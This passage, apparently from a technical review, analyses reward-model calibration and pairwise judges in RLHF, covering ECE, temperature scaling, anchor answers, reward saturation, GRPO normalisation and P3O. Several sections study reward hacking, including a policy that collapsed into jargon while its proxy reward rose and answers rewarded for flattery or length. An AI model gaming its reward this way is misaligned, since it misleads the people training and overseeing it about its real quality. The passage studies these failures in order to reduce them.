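Suppose two judges each pick the labelled winner in 80% of pairs. One always reports a probability of 0.80 for its choice and the other always reports 0.99. They are equally accurate, but the first has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0 and the second has an ECE of 0.19.

Pairwise-RL's accuracy table does not establish its calibration claim. A calibrated judge could have the reported accuracy of 0.695 on familiar data, but so could a judge that always reports 0.99 confidence in its choice and has an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.3. Averaging predictions over the two answer orders pulls conflicting predictions towards 0.5, which improves calibration if the judge is overconfident but worsens it if the judge is underconfident.

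A low ECE is not enough either. A judge that reports 0.5 for every pair has an ECE of 0 when the test includes both orders, and it is useless. The *Brier score* penalises this as well. It is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. For predictions of $p$ that come true with frequency $f$, the average is

$$(p-f)^2 + f(1-f)$$

The first term measures miscalibration. The second is the uncertainty that remains even if $p$ is exactly right, and it is smaller for a judge that separates clear cases from close ones. The judge in the table has a Brier score of 0.207, of which only 0.014 comes from miscalibration. The judge that always reports 0.5 has a worse score of 0.25.

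*Temperature scaling* is a simple repair for miscalibration. Developers convert each win probability to log-odds, divide by a number $T$, and convert back:

$$p_T = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

They choose $T$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss on one set of held-out pairs and should measure the ECE on another. In the example, the best value is about 2. It turns 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 into 0.55, 0.67 and 0.81, and the ECE on those pairs falls from 0.105 to 0.022. Accuracy doesn't change because every prediction stays on the same side of 0.5. A single $T$ cannot correct a judge that is overconfident on cooking and underconfident on law.

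For a scalar model, this correction divides every score by $T$. That has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by $T$ in the standard RLHF objective, and in GRPO the division by the standard deviation cancels it. Uniform overconfidence in a scalar model is therefore a minor problem, and developers may have already corrected it without noticing when they tuned $\beta$.

The correction is less uniform when the win probability itself is the reward. With $T = 2$, the difference between 0.50 and 0.60 halves, while the difference between 0.95 and 0.99 grows from 0.04 to about 0.10. Calibration therefore matters more for this kind of reward than for ordinary scores, because an overconfident judge makes the rewards for answers it strongly favours too similar.

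### Measured calibration of reward models

Researchers have recently published several calibration measurements for reward models, but they tested different predictions against different standards.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a generative judge that reads one answer and rates it from 1 to 9 without writing out its reasoning. The method uses the probabilities of all nine ratings, not just the most likely one. An answer's win probability is the chance that a rating drawn for it exceeds a rating drawn for the other answer. If answer A is equally likely to get a 6 or an 8, and answer B a 5 or a 7, A wins in three of the four combinations, so its win probability is 0.75. Ties count as a win for neither answer, so the two win probabilities can add up to less than 1.

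The researchers first trained the judge on preference pairs. In a second version, they added quality labels and trained the judge to put its probability on the top three digits for "good", the middle three for "normal" and the bottom three for "bad". On RewardBench, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was 26.7% before this training, 10.6% after training on pairs and 5.2% with the quality labels added.

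The researchers produced these figures by grouping the ratings into the three quality levels and comparing the judge's confidence with labels checked by GPT-4o and people, so the figures do not describe win probabilities. This is closer to testing whether ratings are comparable across prompts, because "good" should mean the same on every prompt. Some of the improvement is unsurprising, since the second version trained on the same three categories that the test used. Its accuracy on RewardBench pairs fell slightly, from 91.3% to 88.9%. The ECE comparison includes no Bradley-Terry model, so it does not show that scalar models are worse calibrated.

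Thies and colleagues did test scalar models, namely the Bradley-Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each prompt in that benchmark has four answers, one of them correct, if one leaves out a category that allows ties. They turned the four scores into probabilities of being the best answer with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options:

$$P(i \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}+e^{r_4}}$$

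Scores of 1.2, 0.4, 0.9 and −0.1 give the first answer a probability of 0.41. (The paper's appendix has the raw scores in place of the exponentials. Bradley-Terry scores can be negative, so this is presumably shorthand.)

Models with lower calibration error also tended to be more accurate. This correlation was strongest for prompts about safety and staying on topic, and weakest for maths and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that in maths a small slip can make a whole answer wrong, so a model's confidence is a poorer guide to correctness.

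The link between calibration and accuracy is partly arithmetic. The ECE calculation pools the predictions for all four answers, so a model that always gives its first choice a probability near 1 has an ECE of 0.15 if it is right 70% of the time and 0.10 if it is right 80% of the time. It looks better calibrated in the second case, although it is just as certain. The benchmark also has only one correct answer per prompt, so a model that had accurately learned how often labellers disagree could look underconfident on it.

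The measurements in *RewardUQ* come closest to the procedure above. *RewardUQ* compares four methods that predict a reward with a margin of uncertainty. Three add scalar outputs to a language model. The fourth uses the reward implied by a policy trained with DPO, which depends on how much more likely an answer is under that policy than under the reference policy. The researchers trained all four on about 62,000 UltraFeedback pairs and tested them on RewardBench. With Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, every method had an ECE below 0.1. Most of the smaller models' predictions were near 0.5, and the rest were slightly overconfident.

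These results suggest that scalar rewards are not always badly calibrated. But they do not describe a typical scalar model, because the researchers had discarded any settings with an ECE above 0.05 on UltraFeedback. Developers who select only for accuracy may end up with a much worse ECE.

The lack of a fixed zero point in scalar rewards also causes a problem when measuring uncertainty. One method in *RewardUQ* trains several scalar outputs and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. If one output scores both egg answers 5 points higher than another does, the two outputs give the same win probability, but their scores for answer A have a standard deviation of 3.5. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that keeps scores near zero, so that these arbitrary shifts aren't counted as real uncertainty.

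In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a generative judge that reads a coding agent's whole attempt at a task and answers YES or NO to whether it solved the problem. The score is the probability of YES, rescaled so that the probabilities of YES and NO add up to 1. Pairwise-RL obtains its probabilities the same way, except that here the judge sees one attempt instead of two answers, and software tests determine whether the attempt succeeded. On attempts by three agents, the final judge's ECE ranged from 0.047 to 0.080, compared with 0.118 to 0.283 for two earlier judges of the same type.

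The ratio of successes to failures in the training data strongly affected calibration but had little effect on ranking. The ECE on one agent's attempts was 0.080 with two successes for every failure. It rose to 0.349 with one success for every eight failures, probably because the judge had learned to predict failure. When the judge picked the best of 32 attempts, the share of solved tasks fell only from 62.0% to 60.2%. Pairwise-RL avoids this source of error because training on both answer orders makes "yes" and "no" equally common.

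| Source | Type of judge | What it predicts | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* | Generative, digits | Quality level of an answer | 10.6% and 5.2% after training |
| Thies and colleagues | Scalar | Best of four answers | Lower in more accurate models |
| *RewardUQ* | Three scalar, one DPO | Better of two answers | Below 0.1 |
| Shum and colleagues | Generative, YES/NO | Success of a coding attempt | 0.047 to 0.080 |

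All of these judges evaluate one answer at a time, so none of the figures measures the calibration of a pairwise judge. The studies also do not compare pairwise and scalar training of language models on the same preference data.

Thies and colleagues made a related comparison without language models, on small datasets that included 170 rankings of six German political parties. A separate classifier for each pair of options gave better-calibrated win probabilities than a model with one score per option, but the comparison was uneven because only the pairwise classifiers received a correction similar to temperature scaling. Their more informative result was that converting the pairwise probabilities into one score per option made calibration poor. A single score can evidently lose information that the comparisons contain, though it is unclear how much this matters for language models trained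 on far more data.

### Verdict probabilities after written reasoning

The collapse of verdict-word probabilities towards 0 or 1 after written reasoning has a simple explanation. Let $z$ be the analysis and $v$ the verdict. The judge's overall probability of a verdict is an average over all the analyses it might write:

$$p(v \mid x,a,b) = \sum_z p(z \mid x,a,b)\; p(v \mid z,x,a,b)$$

If a judge model gives only a verdict, the probability of the verdict word reflects its uncertainty, but if it writes out its reasoning first, most of the uncertainty is in which analysis it writes. The verdict probability then predicts only how that analysis ends, not how people would choose.

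Suppose a judge favours A in 75% of its analyses, and people also prefer A 75% of the time. Its overall probability of favouring A is perfectly calibrated. But a developer who samples one analysis will see a probability of about 0.99 for A three times in four and about 0.01 otherwise. Over many such pairs, the sampled verdict agrees with a labeller's choice only 62.5% of the time, while its confidence is about 99%, so the ECE is about 0.37.

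Temperature scaling could lower that confidence to 0.625, but it could not separate close calls from clear ones, because the verdict word has nearly the same probability in both cases. The share of sampled analyses that favour A partly distinguishes them, but with eight analyses its standard error is about 0.15, and halving that error requires 32 analyses.

Some training methods make even this share unreliable. Suppose 70% of people prefer A, and reinforcement learning gives the judge 1 point for matching a labeller's choice and 0 otherwise. A judge that picks A in 70% of its analyses scores 0.58 on average, while one that always picks A scores 0.70, so the reward pushes the judge towards certainty. Cross-entropy loss on a bare verdict is lowest when the judge gives A a probability of 0.70, so training with it encourages the judge to report the actual rate.

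In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe this collapse as one reason verdict probabilities make poor rewards. They trained a scalar judge and a generative judge on the same preference data, both starting from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The generative judge was clearly better at ranking answers, but most of its advantage disappeared when its verdict probabilities served as rewards. The collapse would explain this result, but the experiment compared ranking and policy performance, not calibration. They propose building rewards from rankings instead.

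### Calibration error and the policy gradient

Shum and colleagues argue mathematically that a calibrated judge trains a better policy. Let $\tau$ be an attempt by the policy, $c(\tau)$ its correctness (1 or 0), $r(\tau)$ the judge's score, and $g = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$ the direction to move the policy's weights to make the attempt more likely. The ideal update is $\mathbb{E}[c\,g]$, but training with the judge uses $\mathbb{E}[r\,g]$. If the judge is calibrated, $\mathbb{E}[c \mid r] = r$, so attempts that score 0.7, for example, are correct 70% of the time. They conclude that the two updates are then equal on average, and that miscalibration biases the update.

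This conclusion needs another assumption. The full difference between the two updates is

$$\mathbb{E}[r\,g]-\mathbb{E}[c\,g] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r-\mathbb{E}[c\mid r])\,g\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(c,g\mid r)\big]$$

Calibration removes the first term, but the second disappears only if, among attempts with the same score, correctness is uncorrelated on average with the direction of the update. This condition fails when the judge gives the same score to good and bad attempts that the policy could learn to tell apart.

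If a policy writes a correct answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise, a judge that scores both at 0.5 is calibrated, but its expected update is zero and the policy learns nothing. For the same policy, a judge that scores the correct answer at 0.9 and the wrong one at 0.6 has an ECE of 0.35, yet its update is in the right direction, at 30% of the ideal strength. GRPO would rescale those scores, and the policy would learn as if from a perfect judge. Calibration is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a useful update. The judge first has to be able to separate good answers from bad ones.

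The size of the ECE can also be misleading. Adding 0.2 to every score from a calibrated judge would raise its ECE to 0.2 without changing the expected update, because a constant reward favours no attempt over another. A judge that reports half the true probability produces updates that are smaller and vary less, which contradicts Shum and colleagues' claim that miscalibration always makes updates noisier.

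The experiments show that a judge can improve the choice among several attempts and still work poorly for training. Two judges improved that choice by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. Reinforcement learning with the first judge improved steadily, but with the second it became unstable and collapsed. The first judge's calibration error was about a third of the second's.

The first judge was also better at telling successes from failures. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random successful attempt above a random failed one, was 0.095 higher. Both judges had the same amount of training data, but the first judge's data had a larger share of successes and included attempts from more models and sources. In a later test, a policy trained with a poorly calibrated judge solved 15.0% of tasks on Terminal Bench, against 31.3% for one trained with the final judge. These two judges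 also differed in more than calibration, since the poorly calibrated one had about 5,000 training examples and the final one about 100,000.

A cleaner experiment would use a single judge and change only its temperature between training runs. The ranking of attempts, and therefore the AUC, would stay the same, so any difference between the resulting policies would come from the judge's probabilities.

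## Rewarding the policy for beating a fixed answer

A pairwise judge needs two answers, but PPO rewards the policy for one answer at a time. Pairwise-RL therefore gives every prompt a fixed anchor answer and rewards the policy with the probability that its answer beats the anchor. Xu and colleagues expect this reward to be better calibrated across prompts and harder to exploit than a scalar score.

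### One round of training

Developers choose the anchors before training starts. Xu and colleagues call the anchor the "ground truth", although nobody checks that it is correct. They would prefer hand-written answers but consider them too expensive at scale, so they use a scalar reward model to select a best-of-$n$ sample from the reference policy. The pipeline therefore still depends on a scalar model, and if that model favours long answers, the policy will be compared with long answers. However, these anchors resemble the policy's own answers, which should make the judge's comparisons more reliable.

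Training then repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$.
2. The judge compares $y$ with the anchor $y^*$ in both orders, and the average win probability becomes the reward.
3. A value model predicts that reward from the partly written answer, and PPO computes an advantage for each token.
4. PPO updates the policy with its usual clipped objective, and the value model learns from the result.

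The objective is the standard RLHF one, except that the win probability replaces the score. A reward of 0.5 means the judge rates the two answers equally good. If the policy's egg answer receives a reward of 0.65 and the value model predicted 0.50, the answer's first token gets an advantage of 0.15 (at $\lambda = 1$, ignoring the KL penalty). Xu and colleagues use $\lambda = 0.95$ and a very small KL coefficient, $\beta = 0.001$.

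### What the value model sees

The reward depends on the anchor, but the policy's input doesn't include it. Xu and colleagues tried value models with and without the anchor as input. They worried that including it would bias the update, because the value model would be evaluating a different state from the one the policy acts on.

That worry seems overstated. Given the prompt and the text so far, the policy's next token doesn't depend on the anchor. Subtracting an accurate prediction that uses the anchor therefore leaves the expected update unchanged, as subtracting a constant would, and makes individual updates less noisy.

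In the experiment, giving the value model access to the anchor improved the policy's scores in five of six categories. Scores rose from 36.8 to 39.5 on reasoning, from 34.0 to 36.4 on maths and from 15.8 to 18.9 on coding, but fell slightly on instruction following, from 38.4 to 38.0.

The version without the anchor was handicapped, however. Xu and colleagues did not train its value model directly on the win probabilities. They first trained a scalar model $s$ to imitate the pairwise judge, then used its scores to train the value model. The printed loss for the imitation step is

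$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \Big(p(y \succ y^* \mid x) - \big(s(x,y)-s(x,y^*)\big)\Big)^2$$

This loss sets a win probability equal to a difference in scores. Two identical answers have a win probability of 0.5 but a score difference of 0, so no scalar model can satisfy it. The same problem affects other pairs. If one answer beats another with probability 0.7, the target difference is 0.7 in one order and 0.3 in the other, but swapping the answers only reverses the sign, giving −0.7. Subtracting 0.5 from the win probability or passing the score difference through a sigmoid would remove the contradiction.

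The formula may be a misprint, since the paper uses the sigmoid correctly elsewhere. The printed target for the value model also contains only the new answer's score, with no fixed zero point, although the discussion of the results mentions subtracting the anchor's score. Xu and colleagues attribute the poor result to information lost in the imitation step, because a scalar model cannot compare the two texts directly. If they trained with the printed formulas, those formulas could have caused the poor result.

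A simpler test would be to train a value model on the actual win probabilities without showing it the anchor. Each prompt has only one anchor, so the model could learn some of the anchor's effect from the prompt alone. The paper doesn't report this test.

### Choosing the anchor

Xu and colleagues also varied how they selected the anchor, using a smaller model than in their main experiment. "Best of 1" is a single random sample.

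| Anchor | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 5 | 40.6 | 36.2 | 16.6 | 40.1 |
| Best of 1 | 37.4 | 34.5 | 18.6 | 39.2 |
| Best of 5 | 41.0 | 37.0 | 16.6 | 40.7 |
| Best of 10 | 40.3 | 36.7 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Best of 15 | 42.9 | 37.2 | 16.7 | 41.4 |
| Best of 30 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 17.3 | 41.7 |
| Best of 40 | 40.4 | 37.7 | 16.1 | 41.3 |
| Best of 50 | 39.9 | 38.2 | 16.7 | 41.2 |

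The overall score rises by 2.5 points as the anchor goes from a random answer to the best of 30, then falls slightly. Xu and colleagues attribute the fall to the scalar model, whose highest scores become unreliable when it is used to select from many answers. If they are right, choosing the anchor this way over-optimises the scalar model before policy training begins.

The evidence for a real decline is weak. The drop is half a point, the paper gives no error bars, and the maths score keeps rising up to the best of 50. The anchors also barely change. If the scores on a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of 50 is on average only 0.2 standard deviations above the best of 30.

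The worst-of-5 result is more surprising, because a deliberately bad anchor produced a better policy than a random one. Xu and colleagues argue that the worst of 5 is more stable, whereas a random sample may be excellent on one prompt and poor on the next, so the same win probability means different things. The arithmetic partly supports this, since with normally distributed scores the worst of five varies about a third less than a single sample. But the value model takes the anchor as input and can adjust for how hard it is to beat, so it is unclear why the remaining variation should matter so much. The random anchor also gave the best coding score in the table.

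In further runs, they measured an anchor's quality by how rarely an ordinary sample from the reference policy beat it, and its stability by how little that win rate varied across prompts. The final policy was worse when either quality or stability was lower. Both measurements came from the pairwise judge, so neither is an independent check on the anchors.

### The saturation argument

If the win probability depends on a difference in scores, as in the Bradley-Terry model, increasing the policy's lead over the anchor from 0 to 1 raises the win probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while increasing it from 4 to 5 raises it only from 0.982 to 0.993. Xu and colleagues argue that this flattening, or *saturation*, limits reward hacking. Once the policy clearly beats the anchor on a prompt, it has little more to gain there, so training concentrates on prompts where the two scores are close.

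The slope of the curve is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a tie and 0.018 when the policy is 4 points ahead or behind. Improving from −5 to −4 raises the win probability only from 0.007 to 0.018, so the policy learns slowly on the prompts where it most needs to improve.

With a strong anchor, this problem appears at the start of training. If scores on a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 30 answers scores on average about 2 points above a typical one. The typical answer then has a win probability of about 0.11 against that best answer, and the slope of the win probability at that point is about 40% of its maximum.

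*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) uses the logarithm of the win probability instead. Its slope is $1-p$, so the signal stays near full strength for answers far below the reference and weakens only for those above it. If the reference's score is too low, training saturates too early, and if it is too high, the transformation has almost no effect.

Saturation also leaves the order of the answers unchanged. If the judge is a scalar model, the answer with the highest score on a prompt also has the highest win probability, even if its score is high because of a flaw in the model. Saturation only changes how much the policy gains from that answer relative to the KL penalty.

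The exact solution to the RLHF objective shows how much this depends on $\beta$. Suppose two answers score 4 and 5 points above the anchor, and the reference policy writes them equally often. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy would prefer the second by about 22,000 to 1 if trained on raw scores, but only by 1.12 to 1 if trained on win probabilities. At Pairwise-RL's $\beta = 0.001$, the ratio with win probabilities rises to about 80,000 to 1. Training stops well before the policy reaches that optimum, but saturation offers little protection when the KL penalty is so small.

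Xu and colleagues say they could choose such a small coefficient because their judge is robust enough for the policy to move far from its starting point without reward hacking. They compare the policy's final benchmark scores with those of ordinary PPO, but they don't show how its quality, as rated by an independent judge, changed as it moved.

A bounded reward limits how far the optimal policy can move from the reference policy. The optimal policy must score at least as well on the objective as the reference policy, which incurs no KL penalty, and its expected reward can be higher by at most 1. Its KL divergence from the reference policy therefore cannot exceed $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.001$ that limit is 1,000, which is too loose to be useful.

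Bounded rewards also rule out a failure that Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) describe in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They prove that if a reward model's errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are relatively likely, a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the starting model. A win probability lies between 0 and 1, so its error can never exceed 1. But the reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, so this may not have been the main danger in practice.

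Style can still inflate the reward when the policy's answer and the fixed answer are closely matched. If a flattering tone raises the win probability from 0.50 to 0.73, the policy is rewarded for flattery where the curve is steepest. This is a realistic concern, because Tripathi and colleagues found that changing a losing answer's style reversed about 35% of direct comparisons. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a later model trained against fixed reference answers with a pairwise judge. Its developers added a length penalty to the judge's confidence score to stop answers from growing too long, which suggests that they did not rely on saturation alone.

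### The bound on a single update

The appendix to Pairwise-RL offers a mathematical argument that smaller advantages make training safer. For one step of plain gradient ascent with step size $\alpha$, it derives the approximate bound

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}) \;\lesssim\; \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[A^2]\,\big(\mathrm{Tr}\,F\big)^2$$

Here $A$ is the advantage and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its weights. Saturation shrinks the advantages on prompts the policy has nearly mastered, which lowers the bound.

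The bound covers one update, not the total drift from the reference policy. Suppose each update has a KL divergence of 0.0001. If 1,000 updates point in random directions, their combined divergence is about 0.1. If they all point the same way, it is 100 under the quadratic approximation behind the bound, in which KL divergence grows with the square of the distance. A consistent flaw in the judge would push updates in the same direction.

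Dividing all rewards by ten would also lower the bound, without making the judge harder to fool. It might not even slow training much, because developers usually train language models with the Adam optimiser, which rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients and so largely cancels a uniform reduction. Saturation would still shift effort from prompts the policy has mastered to those where the comparison is close, but the bound doesn't measure whether that reduces reward hacking.

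### Tests of saturation with a scalar model

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested saturation without a pairwise judge. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses an ordinary scalar model to score the policy's answer and one or more answers from the reference policy:

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y^m_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

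This is the Bradley-Terry probability of beating a reference answer, averaged over $M$ reference answers. The policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, so the score differences are initially close to zero, where the sigmoid is steepest.

The main experiment used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, on about 33,000 UltraFeedback examples. DeepSeek-V3 then compared each trained policy's answers with those of the starting model. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark after one pass through the training data.

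| Reward | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Clipped around a running mean | 0.0% |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

The policy trained on raw scores collapsed. Its proxy reward kept rising while it gave answers such as a string of aerospace jargon when asked for presentation slides. Training with PAR prevented this, although the resulting policy's answers were still about a third longer than the starting model's.

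Linear rescaling, which has no saturating curve, achieved most of the improvement. Keeping rewards small may therefore have mattered more than the shape of the sigmoid. Smaller rewards also give the KL penalty more weight at the same coefficient, and Fu and colleagues found that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate with raw scores. The clipped reward probably failed because its upper limit rose with the running mean. The best evidence for the sigmoid comes from a second pass through the data, in which linear rescaling began to over-optimise while PAR's win rate stayed high.

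On a different dataset, PAR also prevented PPO from collapsing with Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, but it made little difference with Qwen3-4B, which was stable without it. PAR's main benefit was to give developers a longer period in which they could stop training safely. It did little to improve a run's best checkpoint.

To check the automatic judge, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of answers from PAR runs. One preferred the trained policy's answer in 70.0% of pairs and the other in 71.5%. GPT-5-nano, the judge for these later experiments, chose it in 68.5%.

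Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's effect to the value model. Large rewards vary more and are harder to predict, so the value model's errors produce erratic advantages and overly aggressive updates. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), on another ByteDance model, also reports steadier training when the reward is a pairwise judge's yes/no probability, especially in runs that also used rewards from automatic checkers. It suggests this is because the judge produces fewer outlier scores. Neither explanation requires the judge to be better at recognising a hacked answer.

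### How GRPO can undo the damping

GRPO has no value model, so one source of PAR's benefit disappears. Its division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards can also cancel the damping from saturation. Consider the win probabilities of four answers to each of two prompts:

| | Rewards | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly mastered prompt | 0.980, 0.985, 0.990, 0.995 | 0.0056 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
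| Close contest | 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 | 0.112 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

The rewards vary 20 times as much on the second prompt, but the advantages are identical. The judge's scores of 0.990 and 0.995 may not reflect a real difference in quality, yet the policy learns from the gap as if it were large.

The cancellation is almost exact when the answers in a group have similar scores. Let $d_i$ be answer $i$'s lead over the anchor. Near a win probability of $p$, the sigmoid multiplies all small differences in $d_i$ by about $p(1-p)$. It multiplies their standard deviation by the same factor, so

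$$\frac{\sigma(d_i)-\mathrm{mean}(\sigma(d))}{\mathrm{std}(\sigma(d))} \;\approx\; \frac{d_i-\mathrm{mean}(d)}{\mathrm{std}(d)}$$

The policy learns almost what it would have learned from the raw scores. With only two answers per prompt, it learns exactly the same thing, because all that matters is which one scores higher, as *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) also shows.

If the judge gave only 0 or 1, normalisation would reverse the damping. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the weight that GRPO gives to a small improvement. For large groups, it is $1/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the policy's success rate on the prompt. The weight is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 99%, so a small improvement counts about five times as much on the nearly mastered prompt.

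*Pref-GRPO* (2025) attributes reward hacking in image generation to the inflated differences, which it calls an "illusory advantage". The method replaces scalar scores with rewards from pairwise comparisons within the group.

The damage does not always occur. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studied a recommender system whose reward was the share of people who had named an item. Normalisation could give an item named by 1 of 40 people the same advantage as an item named by all 40. The researchers describe this amplification as a worst case. In one run the KL divergence jumped from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps, but another model trained normally once they controlled the length of its output.

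Fu and colleagues' results with GRPO are also mixed. With Llama3.1-8B, the win rate under raw scores fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 as the proxy reward rose. The win rate under PAR also fell as the proxy reward rose, but it ended at 0.62, so PAR kept some of its benefit. With Qwen3-4B, raw scores did slightly better than PAR (0.84 against 0.81). Fu and colleagues did not test GRPO without the division, so their results can't separate the effect of normalisation from that of having no value model.

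Developers can keep the damping by removing the division, a variant called Dr. GRPO. The advantages in the table would then range up to 0.0075 on the nearly mastered prompt and 0.15 on the close contest. Developers can also divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which preserves the differences between prompts. Normalisation can affect the result of training as well as its speed. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) predicted that, with a reward that included a bonus for diverse answers, normalisation would shift the final balance between two answers by up to 0.19. Trained policies with 9 billion parameters came within 0.01 of the prediction.

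### Removing the prompt offset with P3O

The case for Pairwise-RL rests on both saturation and the shifting zero point of scalar rewards. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) solved the zero-point problem without a pairwise judge or an anchor. Its method, P3O, has the policy write two answers to each prompt and uses only the difference between their scalar scores.

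The derivation starts from the ordinary policy gradient, which multiplies an answer's reward by the direction that makes the answer more likely. Subtracting the policy's average reward on the prompt leaves the expected gradient unchanged. PPO uses a value model to predict that average, whereas P3O estimates it from the second answer. Swapping the two answers' roles and averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{2}\;\nabla_\theta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}\right]$$

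If answers A and B in the egg example score 1.2 and 0.4, the update raises the log-probability of A and lowers that of B, each with a weight of 0.4. The update is the same if they score 6.2 and 5.4. Wu and colleagues prove that shifting the rewards by an amount that depends only on the prompt doesn't change P3O's updates, and that the same is true of DPO.

They also prove that PPO lacks this property if its value model starts from the same weights in both cases. The shift affects the advantages most near the end of the answer. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a shift of 5 adds nearly 5 to the last token's advantage but only about 0.4 to the advantage fifty tokens earlier. The effect fades as the value model learns the shift.

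Like PPO, P3O uses clipping, but applies it to the probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens. One version clips each answer separately and the other clips the ratio between them. The second gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence when summarising Reddit posts, although the first reached a slightly higher reward. Xu and colleagues object that treating a whole answer as one action makes it hard to tell which tokens deserve credit.

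In the question-answering experiments, GPT-4 preferred P3O's answers to PPO's in 57.0% of comparisons and to the starting model's in 69.3%. P3O had a higher average reward than PPO (−0.30 against −0.61) but had moved further from the starting model, with a KL divergence of 9.8 against 7.0. Across training, it generally had a higher reward at the same divergence. Those rewards came from the scalar model used in training, so they don't test for over-optimisation, which Wu and colleagues left to future work. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of invariance, because P3O dropped the value model and changed the clipping too.

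Other methods remove the offset in much the same way. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group from each answer's reward. Apart from a constant factor, RLOO is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. With two answers, it gives the P3O gradient before reweighting and clipping.

### The remaining calibration gain

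Once a baseline has removed each prompt's offset, subtracting the anchor's score adds nothing by itself. Any gains from Pairwise-RL must then come from more accurate comparisons, more reliable score gaps between answers, or the conversion to a bounded win probability. Xu and colleagues measured the accuracy of the comparisons but not the calibration of the gaps.

Calibration matters much more once the reward saturates, so the conversion needs an anchor to set the zero point. A sigmoid is steep only near zero. Shifting all scores on a prompt by 5 points would push them onto a flat part of the curve, and a baseline applied afterwards could not restore the lost differences. Fu and colleagues found that applying the sigmoid directly to raw scores worked much worse than PAR, and that a single reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten.

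It also makes the size of the learning signal depend on the anchor's quality. The two egg answers have win probabilities of 0.77 and 0.60 against an anchor with a score of 0, and 0.06 and 0.03 against an anchor with a score of 4. The difference is 0.17 in the first case and less than a fifth of that in the second, although the answers and the labellers' preference between them are the same. A win probability of 0.7 therefore means the same quality on two prompts only if their anchors are equally good.

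Fu and colleagues also checked whether PAR's win probabilities matched DeepSeek-V3's verdicts as training progressed. The two agreed fairly well up to a probability of about 0.8, but above that the reward model's predictions became much less reliable. The sigmoid also starts to flatten there, which reduces the policy's incentive to pursue the least trustworthy rewards, unless normalisation restores it.

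## Other choices of opponent and judge

With a single anchor, everything the policy learns on a prompt depends on one text. Developers can instead add more opponents or let the policy compete with itself. They can also keep training the judge as the policy's answers change, rather than freezing it.

### Counting wins against several opponents

In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues discard the verdict probability and reward an answer for the number of comparisons it wins. They do this because the probabilities collapse to values close to 0 or 1 after the judge writes out its reasoning. In a judge they trained to label answers one at a time, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

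They tried two sets of opponents. *Self-competitive ranking* compares the policy's answers to a prompt with one another. *Anchor-guided ranking* compares each answer with $n$ anchors that the reference policy wrote before training. The rewards are

$$r_{\text{self}}(x,y_i) = \alpha \sum_{j\neq i} \mathbf{1}[y_i \succ y_j], \qquad r_{\text{anchor}}(x,y_i) = \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[y_i \succ a_k]$$

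where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The main experiments use groups of eight answers, eight anchors and $\alpha = 0.1$, so an answer that beats five anchors earns 0.5. GRPO then turns the rewards into advantages. To limit position bias, the procedure picks the order of the two answers at random instead of asking in both orders.

In some experiments the judge compares each pair eight times and the majority decides. The vote counts also help to break cycles. Suppose A beats B by seven votes to one, B beats C by six to two, and C beats A by five to three. If only wins counted, each answer would have one win and the same reward, and GRPO would learn nothing from the prompt. Instead, the procedure starts with the most lopsided pair and ranks A above B, then B above C. Together these imply that A is above C, which overrides the five-to-three vote. The rewards for A, B and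 C become 0.2, 0.1 and 0.

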